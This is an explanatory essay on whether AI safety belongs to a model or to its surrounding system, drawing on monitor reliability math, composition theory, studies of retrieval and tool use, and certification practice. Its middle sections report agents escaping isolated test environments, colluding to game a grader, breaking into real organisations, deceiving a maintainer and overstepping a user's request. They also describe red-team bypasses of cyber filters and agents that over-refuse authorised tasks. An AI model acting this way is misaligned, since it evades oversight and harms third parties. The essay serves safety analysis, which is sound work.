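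Korzekwa's other objection is that capable AI may gain influence outside the environment where its developers are training or testing it. This was mostly a prediction in 2023, but it happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Australia's Medicare portal.

But a model that isn't part of a product can still be part of a system. The Medicare breach required tools and an internet connection, and weights in a file can't do anything until someone runs them. Korzekwa is right that safety measures have to start before release, but that doesn't mean the danger is in the weights alone. Some of the measures he would want, such as isolating the test environment, are changes to a system.

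### Upstream and downstream hazards

The two sides disagree partly because they have different hazards in mind. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the developer's work on a general model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a finished product in its setting "downstream" safety. Downstream safety is the older discipline, with roots in the space and military programmes of about 1950.

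| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could people do with this model, or the model do by itself? | What could go wrong in this particular use? |
| Typical hazard | Helping someone make a biological weapon | A syringe pump giving the wrong dose |
| Typical evidence | Tests of the model's capabilities and attempts by experts to find flaws | Analysis of how faults in the design could lead to harm |
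| In the hospital example | Whether the model could help an attacker | Whether the product ranks an urgent patient too low |

McDermid and colleagues illustrate the downstream approach with a humanoid robot that could be identical in a care home and a factory. In the care home, it might work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can use. In the factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

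Proponents of the downstream view doubt that the capabilities upstream researchers test for are hazards in the engineering sense. A model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself could enable many kinds of harm, but a model might also use it to search for signs of cancer or make pictures of cats. They argue that nobody can assess the risk without knowing the application.

That works well for a robot, whose owner chooses where to put it, but less well for a model that anyone can use through a public website, because the developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing its applications. The developer can reasonably ask what the worst users could do with it when making that decision. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to keep testing models this way, for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

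Engineers have also tried to assess parts without knowing the product they will go into. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor on every wheel, one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or motors only at the back. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

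So neither kind of assessment can replace the other. The model could pass every test of whether it helps with biological weapons and still misread a letter about a diabetic patient's heart attack. The referral product could also run for ten years without harming a patient, even if its model would help an attacker who reached it some other way.

### What a monitor does to the numbers

Downstream engineers sometimes calculate how much safer a monitor makes a system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

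Suppose a component fails on 1 demand in 1,000. A monitor watches it and can bring the system to a safe state. The monitor is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and engineers put the chance that it has any at 1 in 100. A perfect monitor always catches the component's failures. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect one never does. The system then fails only if the component fails *and* the monitor is imperfect:

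P(system fails) ≤ P(component fails) × P(monitor is imperfect) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The system fails at most about once in 100,000 demands. The component itself still fails once in 1,000, and anyone who uses it without the monitor gets that rate. (Rushby's lecture loosely describes the result as the component's reliability times the monitor's chance of being perfect. Taken literally, that would be 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, and the monitor would make the system worse.)

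Multiplying the two probabilities requires them to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby argue that they are, once both numbers are known, because a monitor either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the next demand, so knowing that it has one doesn't help predict whether the component will fail this time. They add a further probability to the bound because the engineers might have misunderstood what both parts were supposed to do. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious figure, which here doubles the total to 2 in 100,000.

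The calculation doesn't work for two ordinary programs, both of which have faults. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together on 1 demand in a million. But suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but they fail together on 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

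Most filters on language models are more like the second program than the hard-wired backup. Developers know that a filter trained on examples will miss some harmful outputs, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and the bound becomes 0.001 × 1, the component's own failure rate. The filter may still prevent many failures, but this calculation doesn't show how many. A filter that misses one harmful output in 100 is different from a monitor with a 1 in 100 chance of having any fault. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) restricts the result to special cases where the second channel is so simple that it could be perfect.

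Simplicity isn't enough either. The hospital's output filter is only a list of fixed rules, but it misses half of the model's errors.

A learned filter may also fail on the same cases as the model, particularly if developers trained both on similar text or built one from the other. Anthropic uses a two-stage filter against cyberattacks on Fable 5. The first stage reads the model's activations and passes suspicious traffic to a second language model. Using the activations may make the filter more effective, but it also makes it harder to argue that the filter and the model will fail independently. McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of common-mode failure, where several parts fail in the same way at the same time, to judge how much protection a set of filters gives.

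The bound also applies to demands that arrive at random. Hospital referrals arrive roughly at random, but attackers look for requests that get through and can try thousands.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's releases in 2026 provide a real version of the two-copies comparison. In June the company released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, with the relevant filters lifted. The weights are the same. Anthropic made these claims about them:

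| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Wrote a full working attack in 88% of trials on a test version of the Firefox browser's code, against 9% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 | No more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Filters restrict access to advanced biology research |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Low in automated tests | Similar to Mythos 5 |

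The two cybersecurity claims are compatible because the model has capabilities that the filters stop Fable 5 from using. On most interfaces, when a filter detects a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Fable 5 users therefore get some answers from a different model, so the name "Fable 5" refers to a system.

Anthropic reasons in its launch announcement that Fable 5 will be similar to Mythos 5 in misaligned behaviour because the underlying model is the same. This inference is sensible for tendencies that come from the weights, but it would fail for cybersecurity, where the difference comes from the filters.

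The September card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how easily the two senses get mixed up. In the summary, Anthropic writes that both have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released, but in the cybersecurity chapter it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true if "Fable 5.1" means the model in the summary and the filtered product in the chapter. A buyer who read only the summary could easily overestimate the product's cyber capabilities.

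The claim about Fable 5 depends on the filters working. Anthropic measured the model's cyber capabilities with the safeguards off and didn't publish separate results for Fable 5, saying its filters had consistently triggered in the tests. In one set of tests, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work by then.

Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute also attacked the filters, and within a few hours they found a way to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get a whole one. A public contest to get past similar filters on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced only two successes, each limited to one task. The contest results are only indirect evidence about Fable 5 because they come from a different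 model.

Which release is safer depends on the hazard, even though the weights are identical. Because anyone can use Fable 5, Anthropic had to consider two additional risks, that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity and biology do little about either.

An integrator that buys Fable 5 through an API also gets its filters, and probably thinks of them as part of the model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that the boundary of what is being assessed is relative. It may be a model alone or an agent with its own safeguards, and either can become a component of a larger system. An integrator therefore needs to know which protections its supplier has added, because it will lose them if it changes supplier.

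### When a model leaves its system

A developer can separate a model from its system by publishing the weights. Anyone can then run a copy without the developer's filters and without the risk of losing an account. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, it would also be publishing those of Mythos 5. The copy would at first keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the new user could train them away, as the experiment with ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests.

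Narayanan and Kapoor think open and closed releases may differ less than people assume, because most defences against misuse have to be outside the model anyway. They accept that closed releases have one notable advantage, since the developer can monitor requests and identify malicious users afterwards. They also recommend asking how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. In 2024 they rated the added risk from open models as low for finding software flaws and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. The rating for software flaws needs revisiting now that models can write working attacks in most trials.

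Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, though only the thief benefits. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritising this. Fable 5's filters don't protect against theft, because the thief would take the weights without the filters. That protection comes from the company's security, which covers the model only while it is on the company's computers.

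Test environments can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio recount that later investigations found about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents had already found a shortcut to the right answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This was unnecessary because the grader checked only whether an answer was correct.

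Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. Its agents were taking part in simulated attacks and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the agents gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. In one incident, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped.

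The isolation failed in both incidents, but only one of the models stopped. This is some of the best evidence that safety depends on the model as well as the system. However, the incidents were not an experiment, and differences in the targets and circumstances may explain part of the contrast.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem in an evaluation where it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developer's cybersecurity filters. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real public software project that wasn't its assigned target, and misled the project's maintainer.

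Lu and Bengio attribute the failures in these cases to the model, the system, or both. They attribute cheating on the task and deceiving people mainly to the model, and open network connections and weak passwords to the system. Some failures, such as carrying on when an agent should have stopped to ask, belong to both. They add that a failure can have causes outside the level they mainly assign it to. A properly isolated environment would have prevented the break-ins, but it might also have left the developers unaware of what their models would do without it. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

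Harm of this kind can happen in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio also describe an Australian who asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking software didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, and the agent removed the person at the front of the list. The user hadn't asked for that and told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't.

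A model can lose its safeguards even while it stays in the same system. If the hospital's output filter crashed and the product kept returning rankings, the clinician would receive 200 errors per 10,000 referrals instead of 100, probably without knowing that anything had changed. The integrator could prevent this by making the product withhold its rankings whenever the filter isn't running.

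## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

If the hospital asks whether the referral product is safe, the integrator might point to the model developer's test results. That argument assumes that a product built on a safe model is also safe. *The AI Safety Paradox*, a blog post by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, claims that when developers see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code, they take it as permission to skip security controls, but it gives no data on how often this happens. The inference is tempting because the model developer has already paid for its tests and testing the whole product costs extra.

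### Promises with conditions

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard method engineers use to infer a system's properties from those of its components. A component's designer promises that it will have some property, provided its surroundings meet a stated condition. In the basic pattern that Rushby describes, component A guarantees property p if its surroundings guarantee q, and component B guarantees q if its surroundings guarantee p. When an engineer connects them, each becomes the other's surroundings, and together they guarantee both properties.

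Reasoning that relies on each component's promise to establish the other's can be circular. If two offices each promise to send a signed contract once the other has sent one, both can keep their promises forever without sending anything. The reasoning is sound for promises to avoid something, such as overheating, if both promises hold at the start and each component keeps its promise for one more step whenever the other has kept its own so far. Neither component can then be the first to fail.

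In practice, the designers of A and B usually work without knowing about each other, so their promises and conditions match only through foresight or luck. Rushby describes an alternative from his colleague Natarajan Shankar, in which the designer of A shows that A works in idealised surroundings, and someone later checks that the real surroundings behave like the ideal ones. For a general-purpose model, the integrator would be responsible for that check.

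Rushby's example is a device for catching random hardware faults. Two identical controllers each calculate a command from the same sensor reading. A checker passes the command on if the two commands match and signals a fault if they don't. The designer wants to promise that the command is correct whenever the checker signals no fault.

Suppose the controllers are meant to double the sensor's reading. The sensor reads 50, so the correct command is 100. If one controller malfunctions and produces 90, the checker detects the mismatch. But if the part that distributes the reading sends 40 to both controllers, both correctly double it to 80, the checker detects no mismatch, and the device issues the wrong command without a warning. The controllers and the checker all worked, but the designer's promise did not hold because it depended on both controllers receiving the correct reading.

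Rushby found this condition with a model checker, a program that searches for ways a design can fail. Each time it found a failure, he added a condition to rule it out, until no failures remained and he had four conditions. Two of them can be broken only by two faults at once, and a small redesign removes the third condition. The remaining condition is the one about the correct reading.

The referral product could fail in the same way. If the integrator ran the model twice on every letter and compared the rankings, but its settings sent the model only the first page, both runs would miss the diabetes on page two and produce the same wrong ranking. Any promise that the model ranks diabetic patients correctly depends on the model receiving the whole letter, a condition that is easy to leave unstated.

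### Two components that keep secrets

Rushby's device failed only after something broke. But in "Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties" (1988), the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two components that each keep information secret on their own can leak it when connected, even if both work perfectly.

His example uses a demanding definition of secrecy, under which whatever an outsider can see must be compatible with any secret messages that users might have sent in. Component A receives secret messages and sends out secret messages of its own at random. At some point it stops and publicly announces whether the total number of messages, in and out, is odd or even. An outsider learns nothing about the incoming messages from this, because the number A sent is hidden. "Odd" could mean three in and none out, or two in and five out. Component B works the same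 way, except that it stops counting when A signals it to.

Now connect them, so that A and B send all their secret messages to each other and only A also receives messages from users. Both components count every message that passes between them. Suppose five do, and a user sends one more:

- A has counted six messages and announces "even".
- B has counted five messages and announces "odd".

An outsider can tell whether users have sent an odd or even number of secret messages by comparing the two announcements, which differ only when the number is odd. Neither announcement reveals anything by itself. The comparison works because each component hid the incoming messages behind its own random traffic, and the other component now counts that traffic too.

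McCullough also defined a stricter kind of secrecy, called restrictiveness. If two components have it, the system made by connecting them has it too. Some security properties are therefore preserved when components are connected, and a developer that wants its component to be safe to combine with others has to test for one of those.

### Two agents and a forbidden outcome

The preprint *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It describes an agent by its set of capabilities and rules of the form "anyone with all of these capabilities can also do that". The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything in A and everything the rules make reachable from it. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

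The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Its smallest case needs three capabilities, which could be these:

- *read*: open patients' records
- *send*: email people outside the hospital
- *disclose*: send patients' records to outsiders, which is forbidden

The only rule is that *read* and *send* together give *disclose*. One agent can read and the other can send:

cl({read}) = {read}

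cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, disclose}

Each agent is safe alone, but the two can disclose records if they work together. This can't happen when every rule requires only one capability, because the pair could then reach only what one or the other could already reach alone.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that such cases exist. Spera concedes that the phenomenon isn't new, since logicians knew of it and security engineers have long studied how attackers combine harmless-looking permissions. Checking components one by one can sometimes give a formal guarantee about the system, although the paper claims it never can, however well the components are designed. If the hospital lets none of its agents email outsiders, it can check this rule agent by agent and then connect them freely, because no combination of them will include *send*. But to choose the rule, someone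 has to know the dangerous combination in advance.

Spera's definition of safety also leaves out most of what the hospital cares about. It treats a capability as either reachable or not, so it can't represent a model that misranks 200 referrals in 10,000, or one that could disclose a record but almost always refuses. It can't properly represent a safeguard either. Removing capabilities never makes anything new reachable, so every subset of a safe set counts as safe. A safe product would therefore stay safe without its output filter, and every part of a safe system would be safe, but neither is true of the referral product.

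To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. About 43% contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Spera counted these steps whether or not they led to harm, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous. Replication on two other benchmarks was still pending. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

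Another of the paper's theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing returns, is false. In the three-capability example, *read* and *send* each add one capability to an empty set, but together they add three. This error doesn't affect the main result.

### Safe models with safe documents

A theorem can't show how often real components combine badly. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) measures what happens when a language model gets documents to work from. Developers often add such retrieval to make answers more accurate, and one might expect trustworthy documents to make them safer too.

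The experiment put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five paragraphs from Wikipedia that best matched the question. An automated judge classified the answers, and two automated judges, used together, classified the documents. In about 95% of cases the documents contained no harmful answer. This table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

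| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were much more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, safe documents contributed 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 7.5 percentage points of unsafe answers, and unsafe documents 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 1.7. So more than four-fifths of the unsafe answers came when a model that had seemed very safe used documents that also seemed safe.

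Some of those answers put harmless information to a harmful use. One model turned an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models added dangerous details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the conversations in which developers train models to refuse for that training to carry over. The instructions changed along with the documents, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

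The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma-7B seemed to get safer with safe documents, but mainly because it was bad at finding information in them and often responded that the answer wasn't there.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and a later experiment had more mixed results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using a search program. They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6.4% of the questions without documents, 41.3% when one document contained the answer, 4.3% when the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, and 0.3% when the documents were random and harmless.

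All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained what the user wanted. Only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was clearly less safe with on-topic documents that lacked the answer than with no documents. Random documents gave the safest results, partly because models responded that they lacked the information. A longer input alone therefore doesn't explain the unsafe answers.

The two studies also disagree about how to choose a model. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That held for the safest model in the later study, but Qwen fell from third safest of the five without documents to least safe with relevant ones. An integrator who ranked the models by ordinary safety tests could have badly misjudged Qwen.

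Both studies measured whether models answer harmful questions, not whether they make medical mistakes. If the referral product's integrator let the model look up treatment guidelines, the model's rankings might well improve. But the developer tested the model without documents, so those test results would no longer show how it behaves in the product.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

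Tools change a model's surroundings even more than documents do. In the best-controlled comparison, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that accept images, with and without tools. The requests combined a picture with a harmful question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and "How can I do this?" The tools were ordinary ones for labelling an image, zooming in on it, reading text in it and running code on it.

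All eleven models failed to refuse more often when they had tools. These are average failure rates over three benchmarks:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Average of all eleven | 32.3% | 38.0% |

The average increase of 5.7 points is moderate, but it appeared for every model on every benchmark, and simpler instructions didn't remove it. The tools' output also seems to matter little. When the experimenters secretly replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original picture, the failure rate stayed at about 34%.

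Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results obscure the harmful request. Failures rose with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is going to help anyway may call more tools. Repeating the original request and picture just before the model answered was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

This study judged only what the models wrote. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied what models do with tools for tasks such as placing trades, retrieving patient records and changing students' grades. They wrote matching chat and tool versions of each request and used fixed rules to detect 20 forbidden actions. Across five open-weight models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden action in the tool version.

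The tool version was also worded differently because it named specific tools, so the gap isn't purely an effect of having tools. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is less reassuring than it looks because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was forbidden. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt helped some models far more than others, cutting the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

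The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the same model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chatbot format but only 3% of the same requests in an agent format. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that about a third of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. An integrator who reviewed only the written replies would have counted those as successful refusals.

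High refusal rates can also mislead, because an agent that refuses nearly everything will pass most safety tests, but a hospital couldn't use it. Yang, Mi and Huang (2026) found in *AgentBoundary* that GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky.

In these comparisons, the model's behaviour changes even though its weights stay the same. Its refusal rate therefore depends partly on what it is connected to, and developers who report a refusal rate should say what the model was connected to when they measured it.

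### Carrying safety claims through a pipeline

None of this means that integrators have to ignore tests of components. Xiaofei Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes recording each safety claim in a form that software can read, then using explicit rules to work out what happens to the claim when engineers change or combine components. A record names the property, how someone measured it, the result, the evidence and the conditions of the test. There are three kinds of rule:

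- **Propagation** covers a change to one component, and may replace the claim with a different one. "This dataset contains no personal data" is a yes-or-no claim, but once a developer trains a model on a dataset, the relevant question is how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised. The new claim needs its own test.
- **Aggregation** covers combining components. One cautious rule is to give the combination the lowest score of any part, so models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 together get 0.6.
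- **Dependency** makes one claim conditional on others. A chatbot might count as truthful only if its documents are accurate and it reliably finds the right ones.

Zhao illustrates the method with a retrieval chatbot. It starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and an engineer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates the new figure as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

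That is right for the documents, whose accuracy adds up in the way Wimsatt's conditions require, but it may be wrong for the answers. If half of users' questions concern topics in the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875.

The lowest-score rule is also less cautious than it seems. Suppose one model withstands 80 of 100 attacks, another withstands 60, and the combination fails if either model does. If the models fail on different attacks, the combination withstands only 40, not the 60 that the rule predicts. An and colleagues' results show the same problem. Llama-3-8B gave safe answers 99.7% of the time without documents, and 94.7% of the document sets were safe, so the rule would predict that at least 94.7% of answers with documents would be safe, but only 90.8% were.

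Zhao doesn't recommend that rule for every combination, and lets engineers choose which rule to use. The method therefore assumes that someone can measure the relevant property and already knows how it behaves when components interact. Zhao suggests signed human reviews for qualities that are hard to measure, and ranges instead of single scores for qualities that are uncertain. The paper gives one illustrative case and doesn't prove that the rules give correct results.

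The method is more convincing as a way to track conditions. When a component changes, the software finds and rechecks every claim that depended on it. It also keeps checking after release. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% in use, and the system automatically restores the previous version.

A model developer could use such a record to state that the model's refusal rate applies only to a chatbot without tools. If an engineer connected a tool, the integrator's software could reject the claim and require a new test. But this works only for conditions that somebody has thought to write down. Rushby's model checker could search for unwritten conditions because his device had only a few parts, each with a precise description. Nobody has such a description for a large language model, so developers mostly discover its conditions by testing it in new surroundings.

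## What a certificate for the whole says about the model

Few hospitals could test a language model in a new setting themselves, so they rely on certificates and approvals. Most of these name the product, the cloud service or the company instead of the model. To work out what such a document implies about the model, a buyer has to distinguish what someone required of the model from what someone found out about it.

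### Integrity levels in cars

In ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers consider how each function of the car could go wrong. They rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the hazard's safety goal takes this level, and that the requirements derived from the goal inherit it. Whoever builds a component to meet one of those requirements then has to work to that level.

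Suppose a carmaker uses a model to help steer its cars. A sudden swerve at motorway speed gets the top rating on all three scales, which is 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability. The standard's table amounts to adding these ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. So the steering model gets ASIL D, while an exact copy that recommends restaurants to the passengers needs only ordinary quality management.

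The steering model inherits its level from the function it serves, but the level is a requirement, and inheriting it doesn't show that the model meets it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the other half of the process, which is showing that the developers worked rigorously enough for that level. "ASIL D" next to a component's name could therefore mean either that the component has to meet the level or that somebody has shown that it does.

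The level can also change while the model stays the same. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers two ways this happens. First, engineers can split a requirement between independent components, so that two parts at ASIL B together satisfy a requirement at ASIL D. If a separate system can cancel a dangerous swerve, the steering model may need to reach only B. Second, when software shares a computer with more critical software, engineers have to treat it as equally critical unless they can show that it won't overwrite the other program's memory or otherwise interfere with it. The restaurant model could then be assigned ASIL D because it shares a computer with ASIL D software.

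A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers break down the safety requirements for the vehicle's function and allocate the AI-related ones to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but sometimes need a human to take over. Without a target, engineers can't tell how good the evidence has to be. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) works through a safety argument about delayed steering and finds the standards' existing solutions incomplete for language models.

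### Parts built for no particular vehicle

A chip supplier often doesn't know which car its chip will go into. ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", designed for an assumed set of safety requirements and surroundings. The integrator must later show that these assumptions hold in the actual vehicle, much as in assume-guarantee reasoning. McDermid and colleagues found this kind of element hard to assess even for an electric motor.

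Careful suppliers word their claims accordingly. Texas Instruments says one such component "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B". This means only that the component can help a carmaker reach ASIL B, though a hurried buyer might read it as "certified to ASIL B". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, likewise defines safe software as software that meets specific safety requirements under the conditions in its safety manual.

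Some evidence about a component can still be reused when the component goes into a new system. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues studied two construction machines that share a software component for moving the lifting arm to a preset position. They attach two kinds of contract to the component. "Strong" contracts must hold in every machine and might require settings to stay within a permitted range. "Weak" contracts hold only in some machines, because, for example, an algorithm's accuracy may depend on the machine's physical properties. The integrator finds the contracts whose assumptions the new machine meets and builds its safety argument from them. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic to write all the relevant information as formal contracts.

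The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996 because of an unchecked assumption about its reused navigation software. The software, which had worked well on Ariane 4, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never exceeded that limit early in its flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed in the backup unit and then in the main one, which ran the same software, even though Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off. The software's record on Ariane 4 was evidence only of how it would perform on rockets that flew similarly.

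### Why aviation authorities don't approve software by itself

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* explains that a "product" in American aviation law is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The FAA approves software as part of one of these, or as part of a piece of equipment such as a radio. The developer's workload depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, a program has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause a crash, 26 if its failure would be a minor nuisance, and none if its failure would have no effect on safety.

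Developers of operating systems and software libraries want to sell the same component for many aircraft, and repeating all the paperwork each time is expensive. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) offers them a procedure:

1. The developer lists which objectives the component meets fully, partly or not at all, along with its assumptions about how others will use it.
2. An integrator puts the component into a real system, confirms the assumptions and does the remaining work.
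3. The FAA approves the aircraft or equipment, and only then writes the developer a letter accepting the component.
4. The next integrator can rely on the letter, but has to check the assumptions again for its own system.

The letter has to emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, so each aircraft needs its own approval. But the FAA doesn't need to review the developer's data again for another aircraft if the component hasn't changed, stays within the limits in the letter and raises no new concerns.

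The FAA has practical reasons for this. The developer usually can't test whether the component will run fast enough on the eventual processor, fit into its memory or work alongside other programs. The developer also can't judge whether its design decisions make the aircraft less safe, because that requires analysing the aircraft. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) gives the example of a program that digitises and compresses speech for aircraft radios. The FAA had accepted it as a reusable component, but only for particular hardware, and an integrator that moved it to different hardware would have to requalify part of it.

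This procedure would work badly for a language model. The developer of conventional flight software can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but nobody can identify the weights that make a model rank heart attacks highly. A model developer could still use the acceptance letter's format to state what it tested, what it assumed and what it left for the integrator to do.

### Protections that come with the cloud

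Inheritance works best in computer security, where US government rules define it formally. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", that range from door locks to procedures for deleting old accounts. An application inherits a control when it is protected by a safeguard that someone else runs and is responsible for.

Suppose the hospital belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the integrator runs the referral product on a commercial cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services against NIST's controls so that each agency doesn't have to start from nothing. Its baselines under the catalogue's fifth revision contain 323 controls for moderate-impact services and 410 for high-impact ones. The agency still has to authorise its own use of the product, but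 it can count the controls the cloud company supplies. The protections might divide as follows.

| Protection | Who supplies it | Does the product get it from the cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and fire suppression at the data centre | Cloud company | Yes |
| Encryption of stored referral letters | Cloud company provides the tools, integrator configures them and manages the keys | Partly |
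| Control over who can log in | Cloud company provides the tools, hospital decides who gets an account | Partly |
| Repair of security flaws in the ranking rules' code | Integrator | No |
| Correct rankings | Nobody, under these controls | No |

Weights on the authorised cloud also inherit the protection of its guards and locks, but only while they stay there. The host's mistakes spread the same way, so if the cloud company's guards let an intruder in, every application in the building loses that protection at once.

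An integrator can easily claim too much from its cloud's authorisation. Its product might run on the authorised cloud but send each letter over the internet to a model on the developer's own servers. The model is still part of the product, but the cloud company's guards don't protect it, and every request sends patients' data outside the authorised system. A buyer therefore needs to know where both the product and the model run.

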